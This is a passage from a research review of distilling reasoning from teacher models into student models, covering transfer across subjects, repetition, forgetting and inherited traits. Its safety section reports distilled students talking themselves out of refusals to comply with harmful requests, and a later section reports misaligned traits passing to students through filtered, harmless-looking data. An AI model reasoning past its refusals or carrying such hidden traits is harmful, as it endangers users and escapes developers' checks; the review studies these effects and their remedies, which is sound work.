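The Countdown result is the most surprising because the game contains so little mathematics. To make 31 from 3, 4 and 7, a player might try 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, then 3 × 7 + 4 = 25, and then 4 × 7 + 3 = 31. A trace of this process shows how to try something, compare it with the goal and try again, but it contains no geometry, algebra or number theory. Yet the student trained on such traces did far better on AIME than the one trained on write-ups of real mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that procedures carry over from one subject to another.

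The procedures help little when the student is weak at mathematics. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out much weaker at mathematics, and training on Countdown traces barely changed its AIME score (1.7% before, 2.3% after). This fits the earlier finding that ten worked examples could greatly raise the score of a Qwen model but barely help other models. The Countdown student probably learned a way of searching from the game and took its mathematics from pretraining.

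The choice of teacher can also determine whether a gain carries over. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.1% on LiveCodeBench before training and 31.0% after training on the mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B, so almost nothing carried over to programming. It reached 42.1% after training on R1's traces for mathematics problems from the same source. That is an 11-point difference between the two teachers' traces on this test, though Ren and colleagues describe the differences between the teachers as modest. Training on a fourth dataset, of human-written solutions, gave the worst result.

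### Student size

The same mathematics traces had very different effects on Qwen3 base models of different sizes. The table gives each score before and after the 640 updates.

| Student | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
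| 8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| 14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

Only the largest student improved substantially in every kind of reasoning. The smallest gained almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, so Ren and colleagues overstate the case when they say its gains were marginal or negative on all benchmarks. But this student got slightly worse at the mathematics it had trained on, so it had no gain in mathematics to carry over to other tasks.

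Its responses to AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA problems still averaged 28,000 to 30,000 tokens at the end of training, so most of them probably hit the limit. On one number theory problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter student checked each candidate, confirmed the result by a second method and answered correctly.

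Some of the gains in the middle of the table are inflated. The 4-billion-parameter base model scored 14.6% on GPQA, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of the rise to 37.9% therefore comes from learning to give one. The collapse at 1.7 billion parameters may not be permanent, since DeepSeek's smaller student succeeded with about 40 times as many examples and a base model trained more heavily on mathematics.

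### Repeating the same traces

To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates, Ren and colleagues compared schedules of 640 updates each. With 32 examples per update, a student can see 20,000 traces once or 2,500 traces eight times (eight epochs). Repeating the smaller set gave higher scores, with 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME, 51.7% against 45.4% on LiveCodeBench and 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA Diamond. The default schedule, which repeats all 20,000 traces eight times, did better still, but it also processed eight times as much text.

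Far more repetition can work too. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one trace per update, and varied the number of different traces. The table gives average accuracy on two AIME exams and GPQA.

| Epochs × traces | Olmo3-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
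| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well after repeated training on 400 traces as after a single pass through 51,200. The single pass even had a slight advantage, because the researchers chose each model's learning rate by how well it worked for one epoch.

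Much of the gain is explained by students finishing their answers again. Olmo students that had seen their data once finished only 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. The gains stopped at about the point where the student could predict nearly every token of its training traces. The 4-billion-parameter model reached that point soonest, peaking at 8 epochs and losing more than half of its best score by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop training, since the loss on unseen traces kept rising even while test scores improved.

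These results qualify the suggestion from *Through the Valley* that extra passes are a poor substitute for more traces. Luo and colleagues made four passes, which may have been too few. Their students were also instruction-tuned models, which could presumably already finish an answer and so had less to gain from repetition. The results do not show that a small dataset is better than a large one when a developer can make several passes over both. In a separate experiment with a good teacher, Kopiczko and colleagues found that more traces and more updates raised the best result further.

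SFT also has a hidden drawback. Developers rarely stop after SFT, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested what happens when training continues on something else. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained with LoRA on its own correct solutions, so it learned no new mathematics. One copy was trained on 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each. A second was trained on 4,480 solutions, once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, equally often, but with a new solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of the test problems, which were drawn from MATH500.

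Each copy then had one epoch of training on everyday instructions. The two that had not repeated any text stayed at about 95%, while the one that had repeated its solutions fell to 86.0%. After a harsher test, 20 updates on the same instructions at three times the learning rate, the copy that had repeated its solutions was at 59.3%, and the other two still hadn't lost anything. The third copy was unharmed although it had seen the same few problems as the damaged one, so the damage comes from repeating the texts, not from a lack of variety in the problems.

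Sheikh offers an explanation based on how LoRA works. It adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix. A small update changes that product by approximately

$$\delta B\,A + B\,\delta A,$$

so the larger $A$ and $B$ already are, the further the same update moves the model. Repetition makes them larger, and later updates moved the repeated copy's weights 1.6 times as far. The account fits the measurements, but Sheikh did not test it causally. Merging the added matrices into the model and starting with new ones prevented the loss from the epoch of ordinary instructions, though not all of the loss from the harsher test.

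Repetition consistently increased the loss across runs and models, but the size of the increase varied, from 12.6 to 61.1 points in the harsher test. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the mathematics performance, so the underlying ability had not been erased. A developer can avoid the problem by sampling a new solution for each pass, which takes more teacher time, or by stopping training earlier. In the main 9-billion-parameter run, a copy saved after about three passes lost at most about three points in both harsh tests.

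These results concern abilities the model already had. On an artificial skill the base model lacked, Sheikh found that repetition mainly hindered learning. Kopiczko and colleagues likewise suggest that repetition draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Repetition is therefore better for teaching a student model to use the mathematics it already knows than for teaching it new mathematics.

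### Old test problems

Removing test problems from the fine-tuning data doesn't rule out memorisation, because the problems may have been in the base model's pretraining data. Comparing scores before and after SFT doesn't rule it out either, because SFT could make memorised solutions easier to recall.

Testing on newer problems partly checks whether the gains come from memorisation. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT raised scores by 39.0 points on the 2024 AIME but only 27.7 on the 2025 exam. RL's gain shrank even more, from 42.7 points to 28.7, so the results don't suggest that SFT relied more on memorised problems than RL did. The later exam may simply have been harder for these models. However, Qwen3 came out after both exams, so it may have seen problems from either one in training.

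Better evidence comes from the results given earlier for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student on the 2025 AIME, an exam newer than its base model, and for VibeThinker-3B in recent programming contests. Both models had trained on the same kinds of problems, so these results support generalisation to new problems but not to new subjects.

The evidence is weaker for new subjects. Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both used version 2 of LiveCodeBench, whose problems predate Qwen3 and so may have been in its training data. However, the students trained on long traces and on write-ups started from the same base model, so they had the same chance to memorise solutions. Contamination could explain the 15-point difference between them only if long traces also make it easier to recall old solutions, which is possible but seems unlikely to account for all of it. A more direct test would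 change the rules of a task, as Chu and colleagues did, and give it to students trained on long traces.

### Why the experiments disagree

Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used the same base model and similar teachers, but Huan's model got worse at programming while Ren's improved greatly. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to Huan's training being too short. That training was indeed short, at only about 138 updates (1.5 epochs on 47,000 problems, with 512 examples per update).

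But that can't be the whole explanation. The 14-billion-parameter student in the later experiment was already above its starting score on LiveCodeBench after 80 updates, and almost 11 points above it after 160. A separate one-epoch run, meant to reproduce the earlier result, reproduced the loss on IFEval but gained 4.7 points on LiveCodeBench, where Huan and colleagues had found a loss of 7.8.

The two experiments must have tested the models differently, because the untrained base model scored 60.4% on MATH500 in one and 77.8% in the other. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so the student that scored 2.3% after SFT in Huan and colleagues' experiment must mostly have failed to answer in the form the scorer expected, rather than judged nearly every statement wrongly. The scorer may have read the thinking part as the answer, or the response may have exceeded the length limit. In the later experiment,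 the corresponding score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. Some of the apparent forgetting in the earlier experiment is therefore probably a mismatch between long responses and tests designed for short ones. This mismatch is a nuisance for anyone who uses such a model, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

The comparison with RL is unsettled too. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems for 640 updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, with 55.1% against 44.0% on LiveCodeBench and 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME. But Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% on AIME with the same base model and RL method, so Ren and colleagues' RL run was clearly far from the best that RL can do. The SFT and RL runs also matched in number of updates but not in total computation, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general. Their comparison does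 show that a poor RL recipe can do worse than a good SFT recipe even outside mathematics, so the slogan doesn't always hold.

Other researchers also attribute the difference to data. Ren and colleagues cite concurrent work, *Rethinking "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which they say shows that the source and mix of the SFT data can change the measured gap considerably. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that handle images as well as text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

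Most of the conflict disappears when the claims are specific. Students are likely to improve in other reasoning subjects when the traces are long and correct, they see the traces several times, and their base model already knows a good deal about those subjects. In the Qwen3 family, that meant reliable gains in science from about 4 billion parameters. Gains in programming depended on the teacher at 8 billion and were large at 14 billion. The case for RL is strongest for general abilities. Both GRPO runs by Ren and colleagues ended 2 to 6 points above the base model on IFEval. The effect of SFT on long traces varied much more: mathematics traces lowered Granite's score by 13 points but raised Qwen3-14B's by 5, and programming traces raised Qwen3-14B's by almost 10.

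## What students lose or inherit

Granite's 13-point loss on IFEval is an example of forgetting, in which training on one task makes a model worse at something it could already do. A student trained on a teacher's solutions may also refuse fewer harmful requests, repeat itself, answer factual questions less reliably and pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it.

### Forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and RL. They trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, Countdown or MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), one task at a time. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and RL used GRPO. They measured the average drop across the other tasks, MATH and two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the drop on the rest,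 in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

| Student and method | IFEval (gain / drop) | MMLU (gain / drop) | Countdown (gain / drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, RL | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, RL | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

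Some of the damage probably comes from a high learning rate. When students trained on their own answers, lowering the rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but they also learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

RL preserves old behaviour better than SFT, although their objectives might suggest the opposite. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which favours covering every kind of response, while RL corresponds to minimising the reverse divergence, which favours concentrating on a few. Chen and colleagues explain the result with a toy model made of bell curves. If the model is a single curve, it can reach the new task only by moving away from the old one, and the reverse divergence does slightly more harm. The overlap with the old behaviour falls by 0.70, against 0.64 for the forward divergence. If the model has one curve for old behaviour and another for new, minimising the reverse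 divergence shifts the second and leaves the first almost unchanged, while minimising the forward divergence moves probability from the old curve to the new target and reduces the overlap by 0.12. A language model with many abilities is presumably more like the two-curve model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the more general rule that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. They first tested this on a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in that network's forgetting, regardless of training method, and 71% in language models with 3 billion parameters.

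Training on a model's own samples keeps the divergence from the original model small because it can reinforce only solutions that the model already writes. Suppose a student solves a counting problem by listing cases in 40% of its attempts and with generating functions in 0.1%. Training could make it correct every time with either method. The divergence would be $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.9$ if the trained model always listed cases, but $\log(1/0.001) \approx 6.9$ if it always used generating functions. (Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, but the same reasoning applies.) Training on a teacher's solutions can require the larger change, and the SFT loss has no term that discourages it.

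However, SFT doesn't have to move a model far. On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, which caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the output of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. The training text therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on seven tasks in turn. Its score on MMMU, a general test with images, fell from 52.1% to 40.1% after SFT and rose to 54.2% after RL, although SFT used ten times the learning rate. They argue that, under RL, the model learns mostly from problems it can sometimes solve. GRPO scores each attempt at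 a problem against the average for its group, so a problem on which every attempt earns the same reward contributes nothing beyond the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Chen and colleagues trained students on correct answers that the students had written before training, which limited the data to problems they could already solve. The students still forgot a great deal. When the students instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the trained task matched or beat that of SFT on the teacher's answers. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so Shenfeld and colleagues' theory is incomplete.

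These losses may differ in size in reasoning distillation. Chen and colleagues used a teacher that wrote ordinary short answers, and their students were already instruction-tuned, so those students had more to lose than the base models that Ren and colleagues trained. Developers can still limit such losses by lowering the learning rate, letting the student write fresh answers for each epoch, or using on-policy distillation.

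### Refusing harmful requests

A student's safety can get worse even when its reasoning improves in every subject. Ren and colleagues gave three base models a set of harmful requests before and after training on mathematics, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Training on long traces substantially increased compliance with the requests in all three models. Training on only the write-ups of the same solutions increased it much less, so most of the increase must come from the thinking part of the traces.

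Before training, the models often refused at once. Afterwards, they typically began their reasoning with a warning, found reasons why an answer would be acceptable, and then answered. Ren and colleagues call this self-rationalisation. Their detector found it in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on the write-ups and 6.3% before training. They suggest that long traces teach a student to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that this habit generalises to safety, so the student treats its own refusal as another obstacle.

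The comparison between the two datasets is strong evidence that long traces weaken refusals, but the explanation is less certain. The detector is rule-based, so a longer response gives it more chances to find a match. Self-rationalisation and compliance were closely correlated (0.979) across the checkpoints of the long-trace training, but both could result from the student learning to deliberate at length. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same behaviour in other reasoning models and traced it to two changes: training on harmless reasoning makes models more compliant in general, and models come to represent a request as less harmful while they reason about it.

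Publicly released students can also become less safe. *SafeChain* (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama student that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and judged only 32.3% of its responses safe. The student was less safe than the instruction-tuned model it started from, which had been through thorough safety training.

The usual remedy is to add examples of safe reasoning to the training data. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small number of these examples restored safe behaviour and preserved reasoning ability. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the quality of the examples matters. Students trained on traces that a teacher wrote without special guidance were much more likely to comply with harmful requests than students trained on traces that showed awareness of the risk. Trimming overthinking and inconsistency from the traces made students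 safer still. Reasoning scores hardly changed, though the students refused somewhat more harmless requests.

Training a student on another model's safety examples can make it safer but worse at reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's students became 25.3% safer after training on safety data from Qwen3-8B, but reasoning performance clearly fell whenever the data came from a different model family. *ThinkSafe* therefore instructs the student to refuse and trains it on the refusals it writes. A plain instruction to refuse worked better than asking the student to assess the risks first, perhaps because the extra reasoning weakened the refusal.

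*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's refusals made them easier to misuse and lowered their GSM8K scores. Removing borderline refusals from the data greatly improved safety but did not prevent the loss in mathematics. That loss is consistent with evidence linking forgetting to off-policy training, since the teacher's refusals are off-policy text for the student.

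### Loops and long answers

A small student may solve part of a problem and then repeat the same passage until it runs out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on two years of AIME problems. It counted a response as looping if a 30-gram, roughly a sentence or two, appeared at least 20 times.

At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 76% and its 32-billion-parameter student in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder problems, with a rate of 51% on the hardest and 13% on the easiest. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute most of the difference to errors in what the student learned.

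One problem involves pairing the letters A to L into six two-letter words. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the pairings correctly, then kept repeating a simple fact about how to form the words without moving on. When the teacher continued from the text just before the loop, it made progress. The student evidently struggled to find the next step, while restating a fact was easy.

A short calculation shows how this produces a loop. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step with probability $1-p = 0.7$ and goes back to an earlier point with probability $p = 0.3$. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of $n = 5$ candidates it is. The probabilities that minimise its loss are then

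$$P(\text{go back}) = p = 0.3, \qquad P(\text{each candidate}) = \frac{1-p}{n} = 0.14.$$

Going back is now the student's most likely single action, although the teacher usually moves forward. The student goes back every time at temperature 0, 90% of the time at 0.2, and 30% of the time at 1. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a graph puzzle with these proportions and found the same pattern, with many loops at low temperature and far fewer at high temperature.

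Loops can also arise when several next steps are equally good. Small errors in training make the student favour one of them, and it tends to favour the same one at similar points. In a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. Each time the student writes a passage, it also becomes more likely to write it again.

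Raising the temperature prevents most loops but does not teach the student the right step. In the example above, the student picks that step with probability 0.14 at temperature 1. If it can undo wrong choices, it needs about seven tries on average, while the teacher needs 1.4. Pipis and colleagues found that students' answers remained much longer than their teacher's at high temperatures. A moderate temperature does not always prevent repetition either. When Ren and colleagues sampled at 0.6, their 1.7-billion-parameter student still repeated the same check dozens of times.

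The better remedies improve what the student learns. Training repeatedly on the same traces helped Kopiczko and colleagues' Olmo student finish far more of its responses, and concise teachers such as gpt-oss produced students that wrote much shorter responses. Neither will help much if the student is too small to distinguish the right step from the alternatives.

### Factual answers and confidence

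Training on mathematics gives a student no new facts about history or geography, but it might help the student use the facts it has. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. Hallucination means stating invented or false information as fact. The table compares DeepSeek's students with the models they started from, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company.

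| Model | SimpleQA, before → after (%) | TriviaQA, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama student, 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama student, 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| R1 (SFT and RL) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |

All four students lost accuracy on average, and the smallest lost the most. Three other models trained with both SFT and RL improved on both tests, as R1 did. RL without SFT first usually lowered accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. These models differ in size, data and developer, so the pattern is only suggestive. Yao and colleagues also class Qwen3-14B, whose average fell by 0.4 points, as trained with SFT alone, although Alibaba's recipe for its small models includes on-policy distillation.

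Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination because it doesn't distinguish an invented answer from an admission of ignorance. Other evidence suggests that reasoning models invent answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two groups who found that these models often fail to recognise and decline unanswerable questions, a problem less common in models without reasoning training.

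Yao and colleagues found that distilled students often tried one line of thought after another, all resting on the same false assumption. This resembles the mathematical loops, except that the wording changes. The students' confidence was also less informative. In models trained with SFT alone or RL alone, the probabilities given to answers poorly matched how often those answers were right, and the models' internal activations carried less information about whether an answer was likely to be right. Models trained with both kept more of that information. Yao and colleagues don't think forgetting fully explains the errors, because how much training changed a model's parameters did not account for them.

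Students get worse on some tests of truthfulness but can improve on others. After training on long mathematics traces, the Qwen3-8B student of Ren and colleagues rose from 50.5% to 71.3% on HaluEval, and InternLM2.5-20B rose from 60.6% to 76.1%. In HaluEval, a model judges a statement it is given, whereas in SimpleQA it must recall a fact. Reasoning can help a model find an inconsistency in a statement, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. RL after SFT is the most promising remedy so far, though it still needs a controlled test. Meanwhile, developers should test factual accuracy separately, since gains in mathematics are weak evidence of it.

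### Traits hidden in filtered data

A student can also acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) asked a teacher that liked owls to write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In the usual set-up, a developer gives the teacher a preference through its instructions and discards any output containing anything other than numbers and separators. The student trains on the rest without the instructions, and the developer then asks it to name its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues showed that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

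They found that the effect largely required teacher and student to come from the same starting model. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why. Let both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's new trait move its parameters by a small amount $d$. For any input, the teacher's output then changes by approximately $Jd$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

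$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the trait changes the probabilities of number sequences at all, imitating those probabilities moves the student towards the trait. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the product can have either sign. The argument covers only a small step, so it does not show how strong the effect will be after full training.

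In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether transfer requires a shared start. They used small Pythia models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the share of runs that showed transfer and the median rise in probability among them.

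| Teacher and student share | Runs with transfer (%) | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting model, but the effect is usually far weaker when they don't. Larger models give a similar result. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Earlier work that both papers cite suggests that ordinary prose may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

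*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the student learns a steering vector because it helps predict the teacher's text. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to bring out a trait. Much of the vector is specific to one model, which would explain why other models pick up less of the trait. Traits that the researchers could not bring out by steering also failed to transfer.

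Researchers disagree about whether the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked when LoRA added a moderate number of parameters and vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the instructions it had trained with, but in only 12.9% when given no instructions. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all of a Pythia model's parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole cause. That model had only 160 million parameters, so it is still unclear how strong the effect is when all of a typical student's parameters are trained.

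Students can inherit useful skills, as well as harmless preferences for animals, from a teacher's answers to unrelated requests. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated everyday requests. They removed anything about letters or spelling, then trained a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a control that used answers from the original model instead, accuracy was 26.6%. Some of what a student gains from a closely related teacher may therefore not depend on the content of the solutions.

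In ordinary reasoning distillation, the teacher and student usually have different starting models, as R1 and its Qwen and Llama students do, so hidden transfer is probably weak. The risk is greater when the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student, and on-policy distillation works best with that same pairing. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation also passes on preferences, and in fewer training steps than SFT, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Checking the answers or filtering the text gives little protection, since the text looks harmless. A developer can choose a teacher from another model family or, if the teacher must be closely related to the student, examine its behaviour and training data before using it.

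## Teacher-written compared with human-written solutions

Student models generally learn less from human-written solutions than from a model's solutions to the same problems. But human-written solutions can't pass on another model's hidden traits, and published ones are usually correct. They were also available long before models could solve competition problems.

### Comparisons on the same problems

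Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Improving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning for Solving Math Problems*. They fine-tuned two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on either the original human solutions to 11,000 MATH problems or GPT-4's solutions to 6,473 of the dataset's problems. The larger model scored 33.4% before fine-tuning, 32.8% after training on the human solutions and 34.8% after training on GPT-4's. The smaller model scored 17.4%, 19.8% and 20.8%, respectively.

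On a test of 500 problems, those gaps amount to only 5 or 10 problems. When each model made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, GPT-4's solutions led by more, 5.0 points for the larger model and 8.8 for the smaller. The human-written set had more examples, so a shortage of examples can't explain its lower scores.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's solutions work better because they take smaller steps. Their example is finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The human solution factorises 200,000 as $2^6 \cdot 5^5$, uses the fact that 20! has more than six factors of 2 but only four of 5, and reaches 40,000 in a few lines. GPT-4's solution is more detailed but reaches the wrong answer. It explains what it is looking for and counts the multiples of every prime up to 20, but it factorises 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$, which is 320,000.

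Chandra and colleagues matched the human and model solutions more closely, using one solution per problem and equal numbers of each kind. The teacher was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They also had it paraphrase the human solutions to MATH and MBPP without adding any detail. The table gives each student's best score.

| Test and student | Human solutions (%) | Paraphrased human solutions (%) | Teacher's correct solutions (%) |
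|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 37 | 34 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 47 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | – | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | – | 58 |

The human solutions came last in every row, and Gemma-2-2B learned more from the teacher's wrong solutions than from the human ones. The GSM8K and MBPP training sets had only 594 and 354 solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B is missing from the mathematics rows because it scored 53% on MATH500 before training and gained little from any of the data.

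Ren and colleagues found the largest losses, using the same 20,480 mathematics problems as in their other tests. The human solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems. The teacher's solutions were Qwen3-32B's short write-ups, with the thinking removed. Each entry in the table gives the score before training, after training on the human solutions and after training on the teacher's write-ups.

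| Student | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 / 74.8 / 82.4 | 37.5 / 20.4 / 40.3 | 61.8 / 59.0 / 69.1 | 64.2 / 52.8 / 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 / 72.5 / 77.4 | 29.1 / 7.9 / 31.8 | 55.2 / 48.2 / 60.9 | 54.8 / 37.8 / 63.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 / 45.7 / 57.9 | 17.6 / 3.9 / 17.9 | 34.3 / 38.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 39.1 / 52.6 |

Training on the human solutions made all three students worse at mathematics, the subject of those solutions, and much worse at programming. Longer training brought little or no recovery, unlike with long traces. One of the students, InternLM2.5-20B, comes from a different model family than the teacher, so the advantage of teacher-written solutions isn't only due to Qwen models learning well from another Qwen model.

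Ren and colleagues treat this as a test of data quality, and the human solutions they used were poor. Many were short and some had missing steps. They also checked the teacher's answers, keeping one correct solution per problem, but did not check the human ones, so the experiment compares filtered model output with unfiltered human text. The result is a fair reason to be cautious about NuminaMath, which other researchers have used to argue that SFT generalises badly, but it is weaker evidence about careful human solutions.

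### When people write out their thinking

Published solutions leave out most of the work of finding them, so two groups asked people to record that work. In Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, the writers were former mathematics competitors who are now students, professors and engineers. They solved 50 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and explained their thinking in detail. The researchers then revised the solutions three times:

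- The second version divided each solution into phases, with headings such as "But wait..." where an approach failed.
- The third added simple special cases near the start, a technique that teachers use with human students.
- The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because the writers had tended to state a conclusion before the reasons for it.

Du and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and on traces from an early version of QwQ-32B for the same 50 problems. They tested it on 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

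| Training data | Pass@1 (%) | Most common of 64 answers (%) | Average tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 5.5 | 15.2 | 2,679 |
| Human, version 2 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2,840 |
| Human, version 3 | 3.9 | 10.9 | 3,088 |
| Human, version 4 | 4.5 | 13.3 | 3,171 |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 7.8 | 18.0 | 2,591 |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw 20 QwQ traces | 10.0 | 15.6 | 1,367 |
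| 2,499 solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12.3 | 14.8 | 1,162 |
| QwQ traces | 19.3 | 33.6 | 3,444 |

None of the revisions helped. The students trained on human-written solutions scored about the same as the untrained model with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt (5.4%). Their most common answers were right about as often as those of the student trained on ordinary model solutions, so their problem seems to have been inconsistency more than lack of knowledge.

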